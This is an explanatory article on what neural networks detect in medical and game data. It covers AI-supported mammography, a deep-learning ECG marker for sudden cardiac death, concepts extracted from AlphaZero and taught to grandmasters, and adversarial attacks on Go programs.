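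Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each one, and the program also helped them find suspicious areas (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, health and every other confounder, including unknown ones. The trial also took place in ordinary screening, so cancer was as rare as it is in practice and radiologists acted on what they saw.

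Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers.

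That is a drop of 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the numbers are compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial showed that screening with AI was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that it also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

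The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which appeared between screenings. Sensitivity could therefore improve significantly without a clear drop in interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 77, while interval cancers fell by only 11.

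The groups were assigned at random, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, but the total was about 421 with AI and 355 without. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undetected until after the follow-up if AI had not been used. Some would have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would not help the patient, and these figures don't show how many there were of each kind.

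The trial also doesn't show that the AI detected anything people can't. It may have drawn radiologists' attention to spots they could see once they looked. Evidence that a program improves care doesn't show that it has superhuman perception, or the reverse.

Measuring survival from diagnosis could easily make earlier detection of pancreatic cancer seem to help when it does not. Suppose a woman dies a year after her diagnosis. If REDMOD had found the cancer 475 days earlier and she had still died on the same day, her survival after diagnosis would have risen from 1 year to 2.3 years, though she would not have lived any longer. Comparing death rates between randomly assigned groups avoids this error because follow-up starts at assignment rather than diagnosis.

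The Mayo Clinic's next study, AI-PACED, will follow people at high risk and measure detection, false alarms and clinical outcomes. If REDMOD is used for all the participants, the study can show how many cancers the AI finds in practice, but not whether anyone lives longer as a result.

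## Predicting sudden cardiac death from an ordinary heart recording

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, turned part of what a network detects into something doctors can see, which the REDMOD study did not do. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues trained a network to predict from heart recordings who would die suddenly, and tested it in three countries. They then built a second network to draw what the first one responds to. The drawings revealed a sign that cardiologists had never described, although they have used this type of recording for more than a century.

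### Heart recordings and the current test

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records this activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. Its twelve traces, called leads, show the same heartbeats from different directions. Lead aVL, for example, shows them from the left shoulder. A typical beat has a small bump, a sharp spike and a broader bump. The spike, called the QRS complex, appears while the impulse crosses the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart.

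Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death from a heart-related cause, generally within an hour. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, reports that it kills up to 300,000 people a year in the United States. In many cases the ventricles race (ventricular tachycardia) or quiver (ventricular fibrillation) and stop pumping properly. A defibrillator implanted in the chest can detect these rhythms and end them with a shock.

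Doctors decide who should get a defibrillator mainly by ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out, which they measure with ultrasound. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast by a physician and an AI researcher, gives 55% to 70% as the usual range. Obermeyer and colleagues counted 35% or less as reduced. But according to Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, more than two thirds of people who have a cardiac arrest don't have a low ejection fraction. Many people who get a defibrillator never need it, and Obermeyer and Gossen, in *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, say two thirds of the devices never fire.

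### Learning from death certificates

The researchers linked 441,614 ECGs from Halland, a region of Sweden, to death certificates. The certificates served as labels, as later diagnoses did in the pancreas study. The network was a standard design with 64 layers. Obermeyer considers the data the interesting part and says of the network, "There's nothing interesting about it," in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*.

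Sudden death within a year followed only about one ECG in 200, so the network had few positive examples to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it on several related tasks at the same time, as Code & Cure explain. One task was to predict sudden cardiac death among all patients, and another was to predict a reduced ejection fraction among those who had the ultrasound. A third was to tell sudden deaths from other deaths among patients who died within a year. Signs of general frailty are little help with the third task, because all these patients were close to death.

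Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports the published results, from 119,541 ECGs of 35,885 patients under 80. The network's AUC was 0.872. It flagged 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and this group had a 7.0% yearly rate of sudden cardiac death. Patients with a reduced ejection fraction made up 1.9% of the sample and had a yearly rate of 4.6%.

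*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*. The figures in that file are for an earlier network, which the team had trained on half as many patients and which had an AUC of 0.837.

Dockrill reports that the ejection fraction missed 86.1% of the patients the final network flagged. It probably missed many of them because nobody had measured it. Among the ECGs the earlier network flagged, about 53% came from patients with no ejection fraction on record, 28% from patients with a measurement above 35%, and 19% from patients with a reduced one. The better evidence is that the final network also found a high-risk group among patients with a measured, normal ejection fraction. That group's yearly rate of sudden death was 6.4%, higher than the rate for patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

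Still, about 93 of every 100 patients in the high-risk group don't die suddenly within the year. The earlier network's high-risk group included only 20% of all the sudden deaths, and the group with a reduced ejection fraction included 18%. The two tests mostly flag different people, so doctors who used both would find more of those at risk.

Age could explain part of the AUC, since older people die suddenly more often, but it doesn't explain the high-risk group's higher rate of sudden death. After adjusting for age and sex, Obermeyer and Gossen estimated that the group's yearly rate was 5.4 percentage points above everyone else's.

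### The lockbox and the placebo test

Researchers who try many versions of a network on the same test data may choose one that suits those data by luck. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore divided the Swedish patients at random into three groups. They trained the earlier network on 30% of the patients and tested it on another 30% throughout development and peer review. Nobody on the team opened the data of the remaining 40%, which they called the lockbox. In the *Peer Review File*, Obermeyer tells the editor that if the paper moved forward, the team would retrain the network in the same way on the other 60%, freeze it, and run it on the lockbox. He accepts that the result might change the editor's mind.

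The network's AUC rose from 0.837 to 0.872 on the lockbox ECGs, when it should have dropped if the team had unknowingly tuned the network to its earlier test data. The extra training data probably explain the rise, because the AUC on American recordings also rose, from 0.792 to 0.822. But testing on the lockbox ECGs can't reveal a shortcut, because they came from the same region as the other ECGs.

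A negative control, which the team calls a placebo test, gives some protection against shortcuts. It used data from a Taiwanese hospital registry of cardiac arrests, in which investigators had established the cause of each arrest. Some arrests begin with a failure of the heart's rhythm, and others have a different cause, such as a lack of oxygen. A network that detects a danger to the rhythm should do well on the first kind and badly on the second, while one that detects only frailty should do about equally well on both. The earlier network's AUC was 0.769 for distinguishing patients who later had a rhythm-related arrest from controls, and 0.585 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.66) for the other arrests.

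The network was therefore much better at predicting the deaths a defibrillator might prevent. But in the Swedish data, it also seems to detect poor health in general. By a rough calculation from the regression in Obermeyer and Gossen, people in the high-risk group were about 13 times as likely as others of the same age and sex to die suddenly, and about five times as likely to die in some other way. Only about one in five deaths in the group was sudden.

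One referee raised a similar doubt, asking whether the network was picking out people whose deaths no defibrillator could prevent. Among the Swedish patients with the highest predicted risk, recorded ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation made up a smaller share of events, and sudden deaths a larger share. The team replied that such patients may die before anyone records the rhythm. In a simulation, the same pattern appeared when doctors tested patients in the riskiest tenth about 10% less often. The simulation shows that missing records could explain the pattern, but not that they do. The team told the referee that the paper would mention both possibilities.

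### Carrying the threshold abroad

In past trials of defibrillators, patients who did not receive one typically died suddenly at a rate of 4.9% a year. The researchers set the cut-off for high risk so that the Swedish high-risk group would have at least that rate, which meant a predicted risk of 4.0% for the earlier network. In their first manuscript, they then flagged the top 1.8% of patients in every country. The referee objected that a hospital can't do this without already knowing how risk is distributed among its patients.

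The team then applied the 4.0% cut-off unchanged. It flagged 1.8% of the ECGs in Sweden, 5.4% in Taiwan and 22.6% in the American data, which came from California. Among the flagged Americans, 10.9% had a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation within a year, compared with 3.8% of all the Americans. The cut-off separates higher from lower risk, but no health system could offer defibrillators to almost a quarter of the people who have an ECG. Patient Care Online reports a much higher American rate for the final network, 29.1%, but only for the riskiest 2.2% of the American ECGs. A hospital would need to know its own distribution of scores to find that group.

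In the *Peer Review File*, the team attributes the large American group to a sicker population with less equal access to care. The average predicted risk was 2.9% in the United States and 0.5% in Sweden. Some of this difference could instead come from the equipment or from who gets an ECG in each country. Recorded rhythm problems increased with predicted risk, which supports the model's ranking of patients. However, the American data contained dangerous rhythms instead of sudden deaths, so they can't show whether a predicted 4% risk of sudden death is accurate in California.

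Another referee thought these differences in outcome made the foreign tests so hard to interpret that the paper might drop them. The Swedish outcome came from death certificates, the American one from recorded rhythms, and the Taiwanese one from investigated arrests among emergency patients. The team kept the tests because each outcome has different faults. Death certificates can record the wrong cause, and doctors record a dangerous rhythm only if someone is monitoring the heart. A network that had only learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates would have been unlikely to succeed in the other two countries. The argument is reasonable, but the Taiwanese test is small, with only about 67 rhythm-related cases among 4,107 ECGs.

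The same referee noticed that the earlier network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), although it had trained only on Swedes. The team suggests that risk varies more among Americans, which makes them easier to rank, and that American hospitals record these rhythms more often because insurers pay more when a patient has them. The predicted risks did vary more in the American data. The researchers couldn't check the second explanation, because they found only a handful of Swedish patients with a record of wearing a heart monitor.

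### Generative morphing, step by step

Unlike a saliency map, generative morphing can show how a high-risk ECG differs from a low-risk one. Code & Cure describe the method in detail:

1. The researchers trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, on real heartbeats. One half of it, the encoder, compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, draws a heartbeat from such a list. Training also arranges the lists so that a slightly altered list still produces a realistic heartbeat.
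2. They started with a heartbeat from a real low-risk patient and converted it into its list of numbers.
3. The decoder drew the heartbeat, and the first network estimated its risk.
4. A computer calculated how a small change in each number would affect the risk, and moved all the numbers slightly in the direction that increased it.
5. The researchers repeated the third and fourth steps thousands of times. The successive drawings make up a film of one heartbeat turning from low-risk to high-risk.

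Each round replaces the list *z* with *z* + *s*∇*R*(*G*(*z*)), where *G*(*z*) is the heartbeat that the decoder draws from *z*, *R* is the predicted risk, and *s* is a small step size. The gradient ∇*R*(*G*(*z*)) gives the direction of change in *z* that raises the risk fastest.

The decoder keeps the result readable. If the computer changed the ECG trace directly, it could raise the predicted risk by adding a faint pattern that means nothing to a cardiologist, like those Veerabadran and colleagues added to photographs. A variational autoencoder can also separate the numbers tied to the diagnosis from the rest of the list, as van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues (2025) did in *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs*.

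Some of the changes in the films were familiar. The overall direction of the current turned to the left, and the spike did not grow as it should from one chest lead to the next, which can indicate heart disease caused by poor blood supply. They are a useful check because they show that morphing can recover signs cardiologists already trust.

The new sign is at the end of the spike in lead aVL. In a low-risk heartbeat, the trace rises, falls sharply below the baseline and returns to it. In a high-risk heartbeat, the trace falls more slowly and never dips below the baseline. The paper calls this a "slurred downstroke".

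Such a film shows what raises the network's estimate, which may differ from what precedes death in real patients. The slur was therefore only a hypothesis, like those the retina researchers drew from their altered photographs. The decoder also limits what morphing can reveal. If it draws single heartbeats, as Code & Cure describe, the films can't show an irregular gap between beats, even if the first network uses it.

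### Turning the slur into a measurement

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the slur by reducing it to two measurements that can be calculated without a neural network. An ECG machine stores the voltage as a series of numbers. The first difference is the change from one number to the next, and the second difference is the change from one first difference to the next. A trace that drops and rebounds sharply has larger differences than one that drifts back to the baseline.

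Suppose an ordinary spike has the values 0, 6, 12, 4, −4, 0, and a slurred one has 0, 6, 12, 7, 3, 0. The first differences are 6, 6, −8, −8, 4 in the ordinary spike and 6, 6, −5, −4, −3 in the slurred one. The absolute values of the first differences add up to 32 in the ordinary spike and 24 in the slurred one, and those of the second differences add up to 26 and 13.

In real patients, low values in lead aVL weakly predicted sudden death. According to the *Peer Review File*, each of the two measurements had an AUC of 0.58. When the researchers used each one to pick out the riskiest 1.8% of ECGs, sudden death followed within a year in 1.4% of cases for the first measurement and 1.6% for the second, compared with an average of 0.5% for all ECGs.

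The measurements don't isolate the slur perfectly. Halving every value in the ordinary spike would also halve both totals without slurring the spike. A spike can be small for reasons unrelated to slurring, such as body fat between the heart and the electrodes. The team controlled for standard ECG features, including the spike's duration but not its height.

One referee also asked whether the slur simply reflected a known sign. A missing dip in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation, a leftward turn of the current that can happen when one branch of the heart's wiring is blocked. The team replied with regressions that included the axis, heart rate and other standard measurements. A patient whose first difference in aVL was one standard deviation lower had a yearly risk of sudden death about 0.10 percentage points higher. The corresponding figure for the axis was 0.08 percentage points.

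The team summarized the new features as adding independent information about as strong as the axis. That is fair for the first difference but too generous for the second difference in aVL, which still predicted dangerous rhythms but no longer predicted sudden death to a statistically significant degree.

### How much of the signal people can see

One referee called the importance of lead aVL "striking and almost startling" and asked whether other leads performed as well. The team had run the morphing several times, and aVL had always shown the most visible change. In reply, they also calculated the two measurements in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead.

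Most of the other leads were about as informative as aVL. The single-lead networks had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the earlier network that used all twelve leads. The aVL network scored 0.79, near the bottom of the range. The simple measurements had a slightly higher AUC in lead III than in aVL. In the regressions, the first difference had at least as large an effect on sudden death in seven of the other eleven leads as it did in aVL.

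The geometry of the leads explains part of this. Three electrodes, on the two arms and the left leg, supply six of the twelve leads, so some of these leads can be calculated from others. For example, the voltage in aVL at every instant equals the voltage in lead I minus half the voltage in lead II. Lead aVL therefore adds no information to leads I and II, but it may show the slur from an angle that makes it easy for people to see.

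The researchers take the spread across leads as a hint of a problem throughout the heart muscle. That may be right, but all twelve leads record the same heart, so a problem in one place could also show up in many of them.

Using all twelve leads still helps to find the people at greatest risk. Among the 1.8% of people each single-lead network ranked as highest risk, between 2.1% and just under 5% died suddenly within a year, compared with 6.1% for the twelve-lead network. The difference matters for smartwatches, which record roughly lead I. Scientific American reports that the researchers consider the loss of accuracy on consumer devices minor. The network trained on lead I alone had an AUC of 0.79, but only 3.4% of its highest-risk group died suddenly within a year.

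The visible sign accounts for only a small part of the network's performance. The earlier network's AUC was 0.34 above chance, while each measurement of the slur in aVL was 0.08 above chance, about a quarter as much. The death rate in the 1.8% ranked riskiest by the network was 5.6 percentage points above average. When the better of the two measurements did the ranking, it was 1.1 points above average, about a fifth as much. These shares are rough because AUCs aren't additive, and a better measurement of the slur might account for more.

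The network that received only aVL, the lead where people can see the slur, scored 0.79, so most of the gap remains even without the other eleven leads. Part of that gap probably comes from features cardiologists already know, such as heart rate or signs of an old heart attack. To find out how much is new, researchers would have to combine the slur with every sign that cardiologists already measure and compare the result with the network, much as Yamashita and colleagues combined 42 measurements of the retina. The exchange with the referees doesn't include that comparison.

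The main published comparison was also with the ejection fraction, not with cardiologists ranking the same ECGs by risk. Doctors do know something about who is in danger. According to figures in Obermeyer and Gossen, among patients the earlier network did not flag, those with a defibrillator died suddenly at about twice the rate of those without one. This is probably because their doctors had recognized a risk that the network missed, though the doctors could use the whole medical record. Cardiologists could now learn to look for the slur, but someone who measured it perfectly and used nothing else would pick the right patient from a random pair only about 58% of the time.

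### What could cause the slur

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the slur comes from fibrosis, thin scarring that scatters the electrical impulse as it passes through the heart muscle. A lead records only the part of the current that flows along its line. If scarring turns the impulse sideways, the trace fades out instead of ending in a sharp dip. Scattered impulses can also cause dangerous rhythms, so fibrosis would explain both the slur and the deaths.

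The evidence is preliminary. Among patients who had also had magnetic resonance scans of the heart, Obermeyer and Gossen report mild, diffuse signs of scarring in 33% of the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones. But doctors order these scans for patients they are worried about, so the scanned patients may not be typical. The researchers plan to compare ECGs with heart tissue samples, which would show directly whether people with the slur have more scarring.

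Other researchers can check the slur more easily than the network. The team has not released the trained network because it is unsure how European privacy law applies. One referee was "disappointed" by this. But anyone with ECGs and death records can calculate the first and second differences. Outside checks are more useful here because Obermeyer is chief science officer of Dandelion Health, and his slides with Gossen propose using AI-derived markers to choose patients for drug trials.

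### What awaits a trial

High-risk patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than the researchers expected, according to Patient Care Online. This doesn't show that the devices saved them, because doctors had chosen who received one. In the earlier figures, high-risk patients with defibrillators had about 14 fewer deaths of all kinds per 100 patients a year than those without, but only about 6 per 100 would have been expected to die suddenly. Preventing all 6 wouldn't explain the whole difference, so either the certificates missed many rhythm-related deaths, or doctors tended to give defibrillators to patients who were more likely to survive anyway.

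When a referee asked a related question, the team replied that doctors do select patients, but that the same method gives a realistic answer where the truth is known. For patients with a reduced ejection fraction, it estimates a benefit close to the one found in randomised trials. This is somewhat reassuring, though doctors may select patients differently when the ejection fraction is normal.

In a prospective study now under way, the researchers will run the network on stored ECGs in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan, and invite high-risk patients and some low-risk ones to wear a heart monitor for two to four weeks. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) describes the monitor as a patch. Because both groups wear the same device, the study avoids bias from some hospitals looking for dangerous rhythms more often than others.

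A four-week monitoring study may need many volunteers. At the 3.4% annual rate that Swedish doctors recorded in the earlier high-risk group, about one patient in 380 would have an episode in that time. At the rate for the Americans at highest risk, one in 45 would. The actual rates could be higher, because a monitor should also record short episodes that end on their own and would otherwise be missed.

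Even a clear result would not show that flagged patients should get defibrillators. To show that, researchers would have to assign the devices at random and compare deaths. If defibrillators cut a 7.0% yearly risk of sudden death by 54.4%, a trial with about 520 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit within a year. If the true benefit were half as large, the trial would need about 2,500 patients in each group to have the same chance. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest centre at Cedars-Sinai and had no part in the study, says in Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose candidates for the device. Obermeyer also advises against getting a defibrillator because of the network's score alone, and suggests using the score to decide who should have further tests.

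## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero sees

In the medical cases, researchers first had to establish that a network detected anything real. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the results of games show who plays better. Programs have been beating world champions since the 1990s, and no human can now match the best of them. The open questions are which patterns such a program recognises and whether people can learn to recognise them too. A program could also win just by calculating further ahead than people can, and then it would have little to teach them.

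In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess. They searched its network for ideas that are missing from human games and tried to teach them to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then tries out sequences of moves and replies, using the network to decide which ones to explore, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, works in much the same way. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo gets stronger when it examines more moves during the search.

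The network begins with random settings. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the games' results. A better network improves the search, which supplies better examples for the next round.

AlphaZero trains without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the trained network. Anyone looking for new ideas in the network therefore has to separate them from familiar ones.

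### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps a player solve a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, called a concept vector. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers. The layer the researchers mainly used produces 16,384. A concept vector assigns a weight to each number in a layer's list, and the weighted sum is a score for how strongly the concept is present.

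To find the vector for a familiar concept, researchers can use positions that people have labelled. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. If AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another because it brings about some idea, the score for that idea should be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected one. For each concept, a computer solves this problem:

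minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and all j ≤ T̃

- v is the concept vector.
- z⁺(t) is the layer's list of numbers for the position t steps into the chosen line.
- z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step j.
- The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
- T is the length of the line, and T̃ is the last step at which a rejected line may branch off, usually five steps before the end.
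- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small sets most weights to zero, so that the vector leaves out irrelevant numbers.

When AlphaZero chooses a line because it avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

As printed, the problem has a useless solution, since a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. The inequalities need a margin, such as requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 point higher. Suppose the layer has only three numbers. At one step they are (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one, and at the next step they are (4, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The first number is higher by 2 on the chosen line both times, so the smallest vector that meets the margin is (½, 0, 0).

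With 16,384 numbers to choose from, a computer can nearly always find some vector that separates a few lines of play, even if that vector reflects no general idea. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On positions that had not been used to find the vectors, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for features that Stockfish, another chess program, calculates. Random vectors should satisfy them about 50% of the time.

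The researchers also pushed the network's internal numbers in the direction of a strategic concept, and its moves then fit that concept better. This is stronger evidence than a read-out like the one for race in chest X-rays because it shows that the direction affects what the network does, but it concerns only concepts people already had.

### Testing whether a concept is useful and new

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers took positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the resulting concept vectors in two ways.

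One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher on the concept than a rejected line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. After 50 rounds of this training, a student could reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play.

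For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less, so the benefit did not come merely from copying a stronger player. But students trained on a concept also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was general. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and counted the independent directions its activity covered for each set. In the main layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, using each set separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every limit they tried. This removed 27.1%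 of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 found at the start.

The novelty test is rather lenient. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage. An idea that every grandmaster knows can also be rare in human games because opponents seldom allow it. The researchers acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective and that any new concept may resemble known ones.

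*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for looking in the later layers. In a different network that plays at grandmaster level, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the later ones. The later layers may contain ideas people don't have, or they may store human ideas in a form that the read-out doesn't detect.

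### The grandmaster study

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess. The published results don't show which player got which score.

The study had three phases. In the first, each player tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the player studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, the player tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier.

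| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives +6 for the fourth player, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a position as "very complicated" and hard to understand.

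All four grandmasters improved, but the study had only 103 scored answers, compared with thousands in the experiment that taught ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But by their own count, the players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero.

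Much of the gain also came from one player. The other players' combined score rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. Luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

A bigger weakness is that the study had no human control group, although the researchers did compare student networks trained on a concept with others trained on random positions. A control group of grandmasters could have spent the second phase studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Without one, the gain could have come from practice with this type of puzzle. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player might learn to distrust the obvious move and look for a quiet, surprising one.

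Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already search for unobvious ideas routinely, so a hint to do so should affect them less than weaker players. That is plausible, but a grandmaster who solved none of the first 12 puzzles could still have improved a lot with such a hint. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. No controlled repeat seems to have been published since.

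The scoring also limits what the study can show about who plays better, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. No player could outscore AlphaZero, and a different move of equal strength would have counted as a mistake. Other researchers can't check the individual answers, because the team withheld them to protect the players' privacy.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

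In one published puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

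The pawn matters because of a line in which White sacrifices the queen four moves later. White captures a knight and lets Black take the queen, then captures a bishop in return. By the usual count, White gives up a queen worth nine points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn worth seven in total. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7. The grandmaster missed the bishop move that makes the sacrifice work.

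In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to an unremarkable square and, several moves later, gives up a pawn that shields White's own king. The concept appears to be a quiet move that improves a piece's position, or provokes a small weakness, in preparation for a sacrifice that brings a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

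Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what unites the examples. They mapped how the vector relates to the vectors for known concepts, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the puzzles, but they would fit many other chess plans too.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the players lacked the concept. It argues that strong players often know an idea and consider it, but reject it because they miss a critical move in their calculation. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, and the queen sacrifice depends on a precise sequence of moves, so on this view AlphaZero's advantage in the puzzle is mostly calculation.

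The experiment with student networks partly answers this, because the students chose their moves without search. After training, they picked AlphaZero's move more often in positions they had not seen, so a network can recognise at least some of these moves without calculating. This doesn't show that grandmasters can. A researcher could test them by showing them the position after the queen sacrifice, once with the pawn on h6 and once on h7, and asking who is winning. If they judged both correctly, their difficulty was probably in calculating that far ahead. If not, they were missing something that AlphaZero's evaluation takes into account.

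### What professional Go players have picked up

A much larger body of evidence comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat a top professional in 2016, and professionals have since trained with similar programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyses professional games from 1980 to 2026. It uses the Go program KataGo to estimate "strategic tension", which is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. When tension is high, one move can affect several groups of stones at once.

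Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals' games are now closer to the programs' games. Beginners' games are also tense, but mainly because of local fights. When the researchers also considered captures and the distance between moves, modern professionals resembled the programs and not the beginners.

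This suggests that people can absorb a program's style without anyone extracting concepts from its network. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that weaker Go programs had appeared by then, though the study can't separate those programs' influence from other changes in professional play. Even with a similar style, people didn't play as well as the programs. In balanced positions, people's error rate rose through the later part of the middle game, while the programs' stayed low.

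### Positions that amateurs judge better

A Go program can also be far stronger than people overall and still misjudge positions that amateurs read correctly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. It won by steering KataGo into positions where it blundered badly, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The opponent itself is weak, and Gleave told Scientific American that his team had beaten it "fairly easily".

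Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the troublesome positions to its training. KataGo then defended well against the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The researchers also put a program through nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents, but another new opponent then beat it 81% of the time at a lower search depth. Finally, they built a Go program on a different type of network, and it had the same weakness.

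Most of the successful opponents exploited variations on one kind of position. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs learned to handle some and failed on others. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. More search reduces the losses but doesn't eliminate them.

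There is little sign that anyone has fixed the problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists it among the imperfections of programs trained this way. The paper also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another strong program, often mishandled a pattern that teachers show to beginners.

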